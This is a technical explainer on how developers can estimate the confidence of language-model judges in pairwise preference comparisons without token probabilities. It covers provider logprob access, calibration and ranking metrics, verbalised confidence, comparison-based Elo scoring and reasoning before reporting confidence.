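# Estimating confidence in language-model preference judgements without token probabilities

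## Pairwise judgements, missing token probabilities and the meaning of confidence

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and chooses between them. Developers use such judges because human comparison is slow and expensive. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) opens with a job of one million pairs, a scale at which human annotation becomes impractical. Developers tally the verdicts to rank models and decide which one to deploy. They also use the verdicts as reward signals in training, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) calls these judges ubiquitous and objects that current practice treats all their judgements as equally reliable, which gives a guess the same weight as a verdict on an obvious pair.

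Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:20. Response A is only "2 hours 30 minutes." Response B is a friendly paragraph that counts two hours to 16:50, adds the remaining time and wrongly gets 2 hours 40 minutes. The judge's prompt contains the question, the two responses labelled A and B, and an instruction to reply with the letter of the better one. The judge might output "A" because response A is correct, or "B" because response B explains its steps, but in either case the letter alone does not show how close the decision was.

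Radharapu and colleagues had some judges name a winner, others score each response, and others choose from a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. In the notation of Jung and colleagues, each of these formats is a function that takes a query and a pair of responses and returns a preference label. They also define a second function that takes the same input and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. Any capable model will give a preference label, but the confidence is hard to obtain.

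### Reading confidence from token probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the judge replies with a single letter, the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position directly measure how strongly it favours one response over the other.

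Interfaces that expose these numbers usually give their natural logarithms, or logprobs. In OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the company's main interface, each output token can come with its own logprob and a list of the most likely alternatives with theirs. Suppose the verdict position shows −0.45 for "A" and −1.05 for "B". Exponentiating gives probabilities of 0.638 and 0.350, and the missing 0.012 belongs to tokens that are not verdicts at all. Dividing by the sum for the two letters removes that remainder:

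P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.638 / 0.988 ≈ 0.65

A vocabulary often has several tokens for the same letter, with and without a leading space, and the letter's probability is the sum of theirs. If "B" is not among the returned alternatives, its exact probability is unknown, but it cannot exceed the smallest probability on the list.

Token probabilities are appealing mainly because they require no extra computation, but they were never a gold standard. Jung and colleagues compared the probability of the chosen label with the majority verdict of human annotators on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval for chat responses and TL;DR for summaries. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the probabilities differed from the observed rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average for chat and 20 for summaries, and were mostly too high. This was surprising because earlier work had found token probabilities well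 calibrated on tasks with few possible answers, and a choice between two responses looks like such a task. The models are from 2024 and the exact figures are out of date, but the result is still a reason not to treat the missing probability as the truth that every substitute has to recover.

### Interfaces that withhold the probabilities

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (version of November 25, 2026) requires developers to remove the logprob parameters from a request unless reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model generates before its answer, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", which implies that neither model returns logprobs under any setting, although OpenAI does not state this directly. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, so developers can still request logprobs from them at that setting.

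Even when an API supports token probabilities, it can fail to return some of them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, developers reported that several models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but gave a server error when a request asked for two or more alternatives. One of them later found that the error was gone in GPT-5.4 but remained in GPT-5.4 mini. A single logprob is enough for a choice between A and B if nearly all the probability is on those two letters, because P(B) is then approximately 1 − P(A).

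The clearest statement about token probabilities from Anthropic's Claude models is in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. As of October 23, 2026, the document stated that the layer ignores requests for logprobs and leaves the corresponding field in the reply empty. The layer drops most unsupported fields without an error message, so a script written for another provider can run to the end without storing any logprobs. Anthropic offers the layer mainly for testing, and its rules do not establish what the native interface returns.

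Google introduced logprobs and then withdrew them from newer models. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced logprobs on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, and suggested classification as one use. By August 2026, a developer, J_Kvt, had reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply said this was intended for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it is consistent with an error message from the service itself. The thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes the message, which states that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support logprobs. The developer who posted it said their requests had worked until that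 day. A later post in that thread claims that 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs too, but J_Kvt's experience contradicts this. Another developer, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no field for requesting logprobs in Google's newer interface.

So access to token probabilities varies by model and setting, and it can disappear overnight. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) concludes that methods which use only a model's visible output are often the only feasible option with commercial models. A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit, but still faces the other obstacle.

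### The verdict token after written reasoning

Many judges now reason before they answer, because this raises their accuracy. The judge generates a comparison of the responses before it gives the letter, and the comparison usually contains the conclusion. If the comparison ends with the conclusion that Response A gives the correct duration, the next token will almost certainly be "A", and its probability mainly measures whether the letter matches that conclusion.

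The mathematics makes the loss plain. Write x for the prompt with its two responses and r for one possible reasoning passage. The judge's overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the passages it might generate:

P(A | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(A | x, r), summed over every r

An interface that returns logprobs for the verdict gives only the last factor, the probability of that verdict given the one passage the judge generated. Suppose that in seven of ten passages about the train, the judge works out the times and chooses A, and in the other three it praises the explanation and chooses B. Each final letter might have a probability of 0.99, but the overall probability that the judge chooses A is about 0.70, and no single call returns that number. Radharapu and colleagues similarly point out that methods that correct the logits of a single output token do not apply to a judge whose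 response runs to many tokens.

Where the interface allows it, turning the reasoning off makes the verdict's token probability available again, but that probability describes the model when it answers at once. Without reasoning, the model may well be less accurate, and it may be uncertain about different pairs. Generating many reasoning passages and counting the verdicts approximates the full sum over possible passages, but it takes many times as much computation.

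### What a confidence of 90% can refer to

Suppose a method assigns 90% confidence to a verdict. The number may mean that the same judge would give the same verdict nine times out of ten. This is repeatability, a property of the judge alone, and measuring it requires no human labels or correct answers.

A confidence of 90% may instead mean that the verdict has a 90% chance of matching what most people would choose. Jung and colleagues use this meaning, taking the response that most annotators preferred as the reference label. There is often no other reference for a choice between two poems or two summaries.

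Or it may mean a 90% chance that the preferred response is correct, if someone can check the answer, as they can for the train question, mathematics problems and programming tasks with tests. Radharapu and colleagues evaluated their judges against both human preferences and correct answers, using a benchmark with about 10,200 pairs for the first and about 12,700 for the second, drawn from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.

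The train question shows that these meanings of confidence can give very different values. A judge biased towards answers with explanations might pick B in ten out of ten runs, and a panel of hurried readers might also prefer B, even though B is wrong. Repeatability would then be perfect and human agreement high, but the chance of correctness would be zero.

Repeatability and accuracy also differ in measured results. Radharapu and colleagues ran each judge ten times per pair and took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, that share differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points on human preferences and 13.7 on checkable answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned as a judge, the gaps were 31 and 26 points. The relationship between repeatability and either kind of accuracy depends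 on the judge and the reference, so a developer has to measure it.

Wang and Zhang distinguish methods that produce an uncertainty score for the input from methods that produce a confidence score for one particular answer. For example, the spread of repeated verdicts measures uncertainty about a pair of responses, while a statement such as "I am 80% sure that A is better" expresses confidence in one verdict on that pair. The two scores usually move in opposite directions, and a developer can convert one into the other for ranking, but the conversion does not by itself give the probability that the verdict is correct.

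### Human disagreement and the Bradley-Terry model

A judge's agreement with people has a ceiling because people disagree with one another. If 60% of readers prefer A, the best possible verdict is A, and it matches a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. The majority of a panel of five independent readers would favour A only about 68% of the time, so a judge that always picked the more popular answer would still disagree with the panel on almost a third of such pairs. When each pair in a dataset is labelled by a single reader, the ceiling is the average share of readers who prefer the more popular answer. If half the pairs split 60 to 40 and the other half 90 to 10, the ceiling is 75%.

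In Jung and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-turbo matched the human majority on 72% of the chat pairs, excluding ties. Without knowing how the human annotators split on each pair, we can't tell how much of the remaining 28% was judge error. Jung and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly collect several human annotations per item and trust the result only when the annotators largely agree, yet accept a single verdict from a model.

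The right confidence score also depends on whether the reference is the majority preference or one person's label. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a judge may have 100% confidence in which response the majority prefers, but its confidence that one person chose that response should still be 60%.

The standard way to connect such splits to quality is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a number for its quality, q, and makes the chance that A wins depend only on the difference:

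P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the quality gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both qualities doesn't change the result. The model explains why low agreement is concentrated in close pairs however good the judge is, because people's own choices are close to random when the gap is near 0.

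The normalised token probability has the same form, since it equals the logistic function of the difference between the two logprobs (0.60 in the earlier example). One can therefore treat that difference as the judge's estimate of the quality gap. An overconfident judge overestimates the gap. If the true gap is 0.41 and the judge's logprobs differ by 2, the judge's normalised probability is 88% on a pair where people split 60 to 40.

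The model's assumptions can fail. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model implies that 84% prefer A to C, and it cannot represent a cycle in which C beats A. It has no term for position bias, a judge's habit of favouring whichever response stands first or second. It also gives the same gap of 0.41 whether every reader wavers, choosing A 60% of the time, or 60% of readers firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The gap measures popularity rather than factual accuracy, so it cannot establish whether the train takes two and a half hours.

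### Calibration, ranking and coverage

Once a developer has chosen a reference, two properties determine how good a confidence score is. The first is calibration, which means that of all verdicts given 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at other levels. The second is ranking, or discrimination, which means that right verdicts tend to receive higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Verdicts are sorted into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each, so zero is perfect. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one,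 with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Consider three judges that give the same 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Judge | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% on all 100 verdicts | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y | 96% on 50 verdicts (48 right), 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
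| Z | 99% on the first 50, 90% on the other 50 | 0.145 | 0.75 |

Judge X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help a developer find the 20 bad labels and discard them. All its verdicts fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is 0. Every comparison of a right verdict with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Anyone can produce such a score by measuring a judge's accuracy once and assigning it to every verdict. The score is still useful for predicting how many labels are wrong, which is about 20 in 100.

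Coverage is the share of verdicts that remain after a developer sets aside those below a confidence threshold. With Judge Y, keeping only the verdicts with 96% confidence gives 50% coverage and 96% accuracy. With Judge X, a threshold of 80% or lower keeps every verdict, and accuracy is 80%. Any higher threshold keeps none. Choosing a threshold that guarantees an error rate is a separate problem, but no threshold can improve accuracy if the score does not rank verdicts by how likely they are to be correct.

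Judge Z's confidence scores rank its verdicts exactly as well as Judge Y's do, but they are all too high. This is easier to fix than Judge X's defect. Given some labelled pairs, a developer can learn that verdicts scored 99% are correct 96% of the time and those scored 90% are correct 64% of the time, and adjust the scores accordingly. Judge X gives every verdict the same score, so no adjustment can turn its scores into Judge Y's.

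Two confidence signals from a real judge can also have similar calibration but differ in how well they identify wrong labels. On the summaries in the study by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.196 and an AUROC of 0.731. The confidence it stated when asked had almost the same ECE, 0.194, but its AUROC was 0.548, barely better than guessing.

One weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. A judge might state 81% confidence on half its verdicts and be right on 70% of them, then state 89% on the other half and always be right. With bins 10 percentage points wide, both groups fall into the same bin, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With 5-point bins, the groups are separated and the ECE is 0.11. Radharapu and colleagues note this sensitivity and rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which accumulates the gaps between confidence and accuracy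 across the sorted scores and needs no bins.

ECE also depends on how hard the pairs are. The fine-tuned Llama judge with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.007 for its stated confidence on RewardBench, a benchmark on which judges are mostly right, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the good result to the easy pairs, because a judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. A calibration figure from one set of pairs is therefore poor evidence about another, and a developer who wants a reliable figure needs labelled pairs that resemble those the judge will be given.

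## Asking the model how sure it is

When token probabilities are unavailable, the simplest substitute is to ask the judge how confident it is. An extra line in the prompt makes the judge output a number along with its verdict, and any model that follows instructions can do this. But the model generates "90%" in the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that the figure matches the model's own token probabilities, let alone the share of its verdicts that are right. Checking the figure against that share requires labelled pairs.

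### Five ways to ask

The sample prompts below ask for confidence in five forms. The replies are ones a judge might give to the train question, where A gives the correct time and B gives the friendlier explanation.

| Format | Sample prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | "Which response is better, A or B? Rate your confidence from 1 (a guess) to 5 (certain)." | A, 4 |
| Percentage for the chosen response | "Choose the better response and give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that your choice is right." | A, 85% |
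| Elicited probability | "What is the probability that A is better than B? Give one number from 0 to 1." | 0.85 |
| Graded verdict | "Choose one: A is much better, A is slightly better, they are equal, B is slightly better, B is much better." | A is much better |
| Separate rating call | "A judge compared these responses and chose A. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this verdict is right?" | 85% |

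A rating from 1 to 5 only ranks verdicts by confidence. The error rate for a rating of 4 is unknown until someone checks how often verdicts rated 4 are right, and two judges may use the same rating very differently. The prompt can describe each level, but the one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) described only the top level, as "very confident".

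A percentage confidence in the chosen response can be tested directly against labelled pairs. In a choice between two responses without ties, the percentage should fall between 50% and 100%, the upper half of the scale, because a judge that gives its own choice a 30% chance should have chosen the other response.

An elicited probability p that response A is better can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A reply of 0.15 means that the judge favours B with 85% confidence, so the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The verdict can't contradict the number because it is derived from it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p also implies a quality gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.7 for a reply of 0.85. The format cannot distinguish a judge that finds the responses equally good from one that can't tell which is better, since both should answer 0.5.

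Graded verdicts express the size of the quality gap, not the judge's certainty. If both responses gave the correct time and one had a spelling mistake, a judge could be certain that the other was slightly better. A judge that can't follow a long proof may have no idea whether A is much better or much worse. But large gaps do make verdicts more accurate. Landesberg looked at pairs that GPT-5 had tied when it scored each response separately, and found that GPT-5's direct comparisons were right 66.3% of the time where the reference scores differed little and 94.1% where they differed most. A graded verdict would therefore be a good confidence signal if the judge estimated the gap accurately.

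Confidence can also be asked for in a separate call, after the choice has been made. A developer can use this method to rate verdicts that are already in a dataset, or have a different model do the rating. However, the rater has to process the question and both responses again, and the words "chose A" in the prompt may bias it towards agreement. If the prompt leaves out the verdict, the call elicits a probability instead of a confidence rating for an existing choice.

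Whatever the format, the prompt should state what makes a verdict correct. If the developer only asks which response is "better", the judge's stated confidence could mean either the chance that A is correct or the chance that most readers prefer it.

### From question answering to preferences

Self-reported confidence began in question answering, where a model reports how sure it is of its answer. Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model to state its confidence. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) prompted models to give their confidence as a number, and reported good results where the set of possible answers was small. Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to a question, each with a stated confidence, and combined them into one score.

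The good results on factual questions with few possible answers may not carry over to choices between two responses. The correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who reads it. When human preferences are the reference, the judge also has to predict the preferences of people it has no information about, so a model that has learned to estimate whether its factual answers are correct can't necessarily tell when people will disagree.

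Jung and colleagues tested this by asking three judges for a numerical confidence and comparing it with how often they agreed with the human majority. The judges were consistently overconfident. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the worst ECE, 0.41, on chat responses. GPT-4-turbo did best, but its ECE on the chat pairs was still 0.215. Its accuracy there was 72%, and average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was at most 94%, and probably not far below that.

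GPT-4-turbo's poor AUROC on summaries was also typical. Across the three judges and two benchmarks, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.61, so it was nearly uninformative as well as too high. Jung and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found GPT-4 about as good as an average human annotator at matching the majority. Even so, GPT-4 greatly overestimated how often the majority would agree with it. The result may not hold for current models, but it shows that good calibration in question answering is weak evidence of good calibration on preference judgements.

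### Elicited probabilities on 490 pairs

Landesberg's results are more encouraging. Landesberg compared two ways of getting a probability from the judge, using 490 pairs of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. One prompt asked for the probability that response A was better. The other asked for a letter, whose token probability Landesberg normalised over A and B. Landesberg then sorted the probabilities into five bins and compared the average in each bin with the share of pairs in which A was better according to the quality scores that came with the responses.

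| Probability for A | Elicited: average | Elicited: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean error over the five bins was 0.12 for the judge's stated probabilities and 0.27 for its token probabilities. When the judge's token probability for A averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time. When its stated probability for A averaged 0.88, A won 76% of the time, so the judge was still overconfident, but by much less.

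These averages are not ECEs, because they weight every bin equally, however few pairs it holds. Landesberg does not give the bin sizes, but the bin errors limit what the ECEs could be. No bin of elicited probabilities has an error above 0.23, so their ECE can't exceed that. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37. If nine in ten were in those ranges, their ECE would be at least 0.27. Elicited probabilities would therefore probably still have the lower ECE, though the gap could change.

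The observed win rates are more of a problem. They should rise with the stated probability, but for elicited probabilities they are 0.12, 0.41, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.76. The dip from 0.53 to 0.46 might be chance. If the 490 pairs were spread evenly, each bin would have 98, and a difference of 0.07 between two such bins is about one standard error. The gap between 0.69 stated and 0.46 observed is harder to attribute to chance unless that bin was very small. On these pairs, a probability near 0 or 1 was informative, but one between 0.2 and 0.8 gave little information about which option was preferred. A developer who took 0.7 at face value would expect about 30% errors but get more than 50%.

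Landesberg also doesn't say which model judged the 490 pairs. GPT-5 is the most likely candidate, since it judged the larger test of 7,000 pairs and the confidence results appear alongside that test. The advantage of elicited probabilities is promising, but it comes from one judge, one prompt and one set of pairs, so it can't yet be treated as a general rule.

Landesberg also recommends elicited probabilities over ratings from 1 to 5, but without evidence, since the paper gives no calibration results for the ratings it included in the comparison. The explanation for the advantage over token probabilities is also uncertain. Landesberg suggests that a token probability measures confidence after the model has committed to an answer, while asking for a probability forces the model to deliberate. But the prompt demanded a single number with no explanation, so the output could not show any deliberation.

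There is independent evidence that token probabilities are extreme. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters choose the more relevant of two search passages. The models' average token probability was between 0.97 and 0.99 on correct verdicts and between 0.95 and 0.98 on incorrect ones. Because these probabilities differ so little between correct and incorrect verdicts, self-reported confidence can be a better measure than they are without being a good one.

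### Overconfidence on pairs with a correct answer

Human disagreement can't explain overconfidence when one response is correct and the other is wrong. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, where the wrong response contains a subtle error in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. Each judge chose a response and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single call.

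The last column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest average confidence the judge could have stated. If the judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals this maximum.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8 points | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points | 82% |
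| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 points | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 points | 95% |

The maximum possible average confidence is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 judges, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. For the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the maximum is 70%. Tian and colleagues found that most of the judges were overconfident in the confidence range where most of their answers fell, so these maximums are probably close to the true averages. If so, the judges stated similar confidence regardless of their accuracy, and the more accurate judges had lower ECEs mainly because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence. A developer can't identify the more reliable of two judges by comparing their stated confidence.

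The lowest accuracies are strange, because a judge with 20% accuracy does far worse than guessing, which would get about half of these pairs right. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. Weak judges might prefer the subtly wrong responses, or the scoring might have counted replies in the wrong format as errors. In the second case, part of Mistral Nemo's very high ECE would reflect bad formatting rather than bad judgement. The results for the stronger judges don't depend on this, and GPT-4.1 still has a high ECE of 26 points.

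Landesberg also found overconfidence in another kind of self-report. When the judge gave 95% confidence intervals for its quality scores, only 74% of them contained the reference value.

### A rating that identified reliable verdicts

A model's self-reported confidence can rank its verdicts well even when the numbers are wrong. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) give the best example in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They showed GPT-5 a reference story and two others, then asked which of the two was closer to the reference in themes, events and outcome, and how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 5. Two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, independently judged each of 100 such sets.

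GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 81% of the time overall. It rated its confidence 5 on 69 verdicts, and 92.8% of those matched the annotators' judgements. These figures imply about 55% agreement on the other 31, barely above chance. Verdicts rated 2 or 3 were near chance, and those rated 4 were not much better. Thennal D K and Hatzel therefore kept only the verdicts rated 5 when they used GPT-5 on thousands of further sets, and they warn that this probably favours the easier cases.

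Treating every rating below 5 as one group gives an AUROC of about 0.76, far above the values that Jung and colleagues found. The newer model may not explain the difference, because the two studies differ in almost everything else as well. Similarity to a reference story is a more definite criterion than quality, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 86% of the sets, which left relatively little human disagreement for GPT-5 to predict. The sample is also small, with only 31 verdicts rated below 5, so the result for each lower rating is based on a handful of stories.

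GPT-5 never used 1, the rating for two stories equally close to the reference. The only useful boundary on its five-point scale was between 5 and the lower ratings. That was enough to filter the labels, but it would not be enough to select the most reliable 30%.

### Why the numbers cluster

Other models' stated confidence clusters in the same way. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions across 12 datasets. A threshold has to keep or reject all of those answers together. Random tie-breaking can split them, but the answers it keeps will be no more accurate on average than the ones it discards.

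Tian and colleagues' results show similar clustering in a judge. GPT-4.1 gave only four of its 350 verdicts a confidence within 5 points of either end of the scale, presumably the top end. It gave 133 a confidence within 10 points and 260 within 15, so nearly three quarters of the verdicts were between 5 and 15 points from an end. The 133 verdicts within 10 points were right 83% of the time, compared with only 54% for the next 127. Rounding both groups to "about 90%" would discard most of the information in the self-report.

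A finer scale doesn't necessarily make a model's scores more varied. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score single responses from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and two similar responses to the same prompt got equal scores 66.5% of the time. These scores measured quality rather than confidence, but a model may well repeat the same few values when giving its confidence as a percentage.

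The cause of the clustering is still uncertain. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too few realistic examples of people estimating their confidence. They cite an earlier finding that the Pile, a large training dataset, has many phrases like "I am 100% confident" rather than careful estimates. Such phrases could plausibly lead models to report high numbers, but their frequency alone doesn't prove that they do. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on text with different expressions of confidence and comparing their reports, which Shrivastava and colleagues didn't do. Tian and colleagues leave the causes of overconfidence to future research. Another common guess is that people who rate chatbot answers reward an assured tone, so training on their ratings raises stated confidence. This would also need a controlled comparison.

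### Comparing confidence across items

Shrivastava and colleagues show the model two questions with its own answers and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly, instead of asking for a numerical confidence score. This comparison can separate two answers that would both have received 0.9. For the same reason, developers ask people which response is better rather than asking them to score each one.

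To apply this to a judge, a developer would first collect verdicts as usual. The developer would then pair each verdict with several others chosen at random and give the judge prompts such as "Here are two comparisons and the verdict you gave on each. Which verdict are you more confident is right?" Chess rating systems can turn the answers into confidence scores by treating each pairing as a game between two verdicts.

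In the version of the Elo system that Shrivastava and colleagues use, every item starts at 1,000 points. Before each match, the current scores S give the winner's expected chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_loser − S_winner) / K))

The winner gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a constant chosen by the developer. Suppose K is 100 and the judge is more confident about the train verdict than about a verdict on two poems. Both verdicts start at 1,000 points, so E is 0.5 and their scores become 1,050 and 950. If the train verdict next beats a verdict on two essays that still has 1,000 points, E is 0.76 and the train verdict gains only 24 points, because the result was less surprising. The program goes through the list of matches several times until the scores settle.

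The Bradley-Terry model can do the same job by fitting all the outcomes at once, with each verdict's score representing confidence instead of quality. A third method, TrueSkill, also tracks how uncertain each score is. All three can handle contradictory results, such as a cycle in which each of three verdicts beats one of the others. The choice between them made little difference in the experiments.

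Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage, from the few most confident answers to the whole set. For GPT-4o, this average was 84.0% with directly stated confidence and 87.2% with Elo scores from comparisons. The gain over stated confidence was largest for Llama 3.1 405B, at 6.1 percentage points, and smallest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.1. The Elo scores also did better than a method that sampled 15 answers with stated confidences, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where they were 0.1 points behind. With GPT-4o, their advantage over that method stopped growing after ten comparisons per question.

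The average fell to 81.9% when GPT-4o saw only the questions, without its own answers, and had to choose which was harder for it. A judge shown the responses without its own verdicts might well lose accuracy in the same way.

These results come from questions with one correct answer, and the method could work less well on preferences. Making ten comparisons for each of 1,000 verdicts would also require 10,000 further calls to the judge, each containing two questions and four responses. Since the judge is again choosing between two items, position bias could affect its reported confidence as well as its verdicts.

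Shrivastava and colleagues finally rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled scores aren't probabilities, even though they fall in the same range. Every batch has one verdict scored 0 and another scored 1, even if all its verdicts are right or all are wrong. A verdict's score can also change from one batch to another. A developer who wants an error rate from these scores has to include labelled pairs in the same tournament as the verdicts being calibrated.

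## Reasoning before reporting confidence

The sample prompts in the previous section ask for a verdict or a number immediately. A developer can instead have the judge write a comparison of the two responses first, hoping that looking for errors will improve both the verdict and the confidence estimate. The judge then bases its number on that comparison as well as the original prompt, so the number's meaning depends on whether it comes before or after the reasoning.

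### What the confidence depends on

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in reasoning models, distinguishes confidence reported before the reasoning from confidence reported after the answer. Confidence reported first can only estimate P(correct | x), the model's chance of getting prompt x right before it tries, while confidence reported last estimates P(correct | x, r, v), the chance that verdict v, reached by reasoning r, is right. Both estimates can be accurate even if they differ a lot. For example, a judge that is sometimes misled by friendly explanations might report 70% before it starts on the train question. After reasoning that correctly counts the minutes, it would be justified in reporting 98%.

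In the simplest procedure, the judge compares the responses, names the better one and gives its confidence as a number, all in one reply. The confidence then depends on the prompt, one reasoning passage and the verdict. Radharapu and colleagues obtained their judges' stated confidence this way.

Alternatively, the judge can give its verdict at once and criticise it afterwards. A second prompt might be "You chose A. Explain how this verdict could be wrong, then give the probability that it is right." Because the verdict comes first, the critique can't make it more accurate, but the confidence depends on the critique as well as the original prompt and the verdict. If the critique finds a serious mistake, the reported probability should drop below 50%, and the developer has to decide in advance whether to reverse the label when that happens.

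A developer can also ask the judge for the best case for A, then the best case for B, and only then for the probability that A is better. The probability then depends on the prompt and the two arguments, with no earlier verdict in the text. This removes one source of pressure towards overconfidence but may cause underconfidence. On the train question, the judge has to argue for B even though B is wrong, and two arguments of equal length could pull the probability towards 0.5 even though the pair is easy.

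### Commitment in the written reasoning

A confidence reported after reasoning, like the verdict token's probability, may reflect only the one passage of reasoning the judge generated. If seven passages in ten favour A, the correct answer, and the judge reports 95% confidence after every one, its average confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 70%.

High confidence after reasoning can be justified. Confidence should rise after a passage that works out the journey time, because it contains real evidence, and should rise much less after one that only praises the friendly tone. But both passages can end with "Response A is better" or "Response B is better" in equally certain words, and the model generates its confidence directly after those words.

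In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless using labels from a language model instead of people. The labelling model received a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles, and chose the less harmful response. They collected 182,831 such comparisons. When the model answered without reasoning, they used its normalised token probabilities as labels, and found that these worked much better than labels of exactly 0 or 1. They also found the probabilities reasonably well calibrated on a separate set of questions.

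Bai and colleagues then added the instruction "Let's think step-by-step". The reasoning usually stated outright which option was better, and the probabilities after it were nearly always close to 0 or 1. They describe these probabilities as "not well-calibrated" and note that obtaining graded labels would have required several reasoning passages per comparison. Instead, they clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly. Clamping to between 40% and 60% improved them further, and they used this range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses.

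Clamping made the labels less extreme without making them more informative. It changes a label of 0.99 to 0.60 and a label of 0.01 to 0.40, so if almost every label starts near 0 or 1, almost every label ends up at 0.40 or 0.60. Under the Bradley-Terry model, changing 0.99 to 0.60 cuts the implied quality gap from 4.6 to 0.41, whether the pair is obvious or doubtful. A developer without token probabilities could get nearly the same labels by assigning 0.6 to whichever response the judge chose. The evidence for the 40% to 60% range is also thin, since Bai and colleagues report the improvement as a qualitative impression, without measurements.

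Their comparison also used different models for the two sets of labels. The labels without reasoning came from a model that had only been pre-trained, while the labels with reasoning came from one further trained on human feedback about helpfulness. Some of the difference in calibration could therefore come from the change of model.

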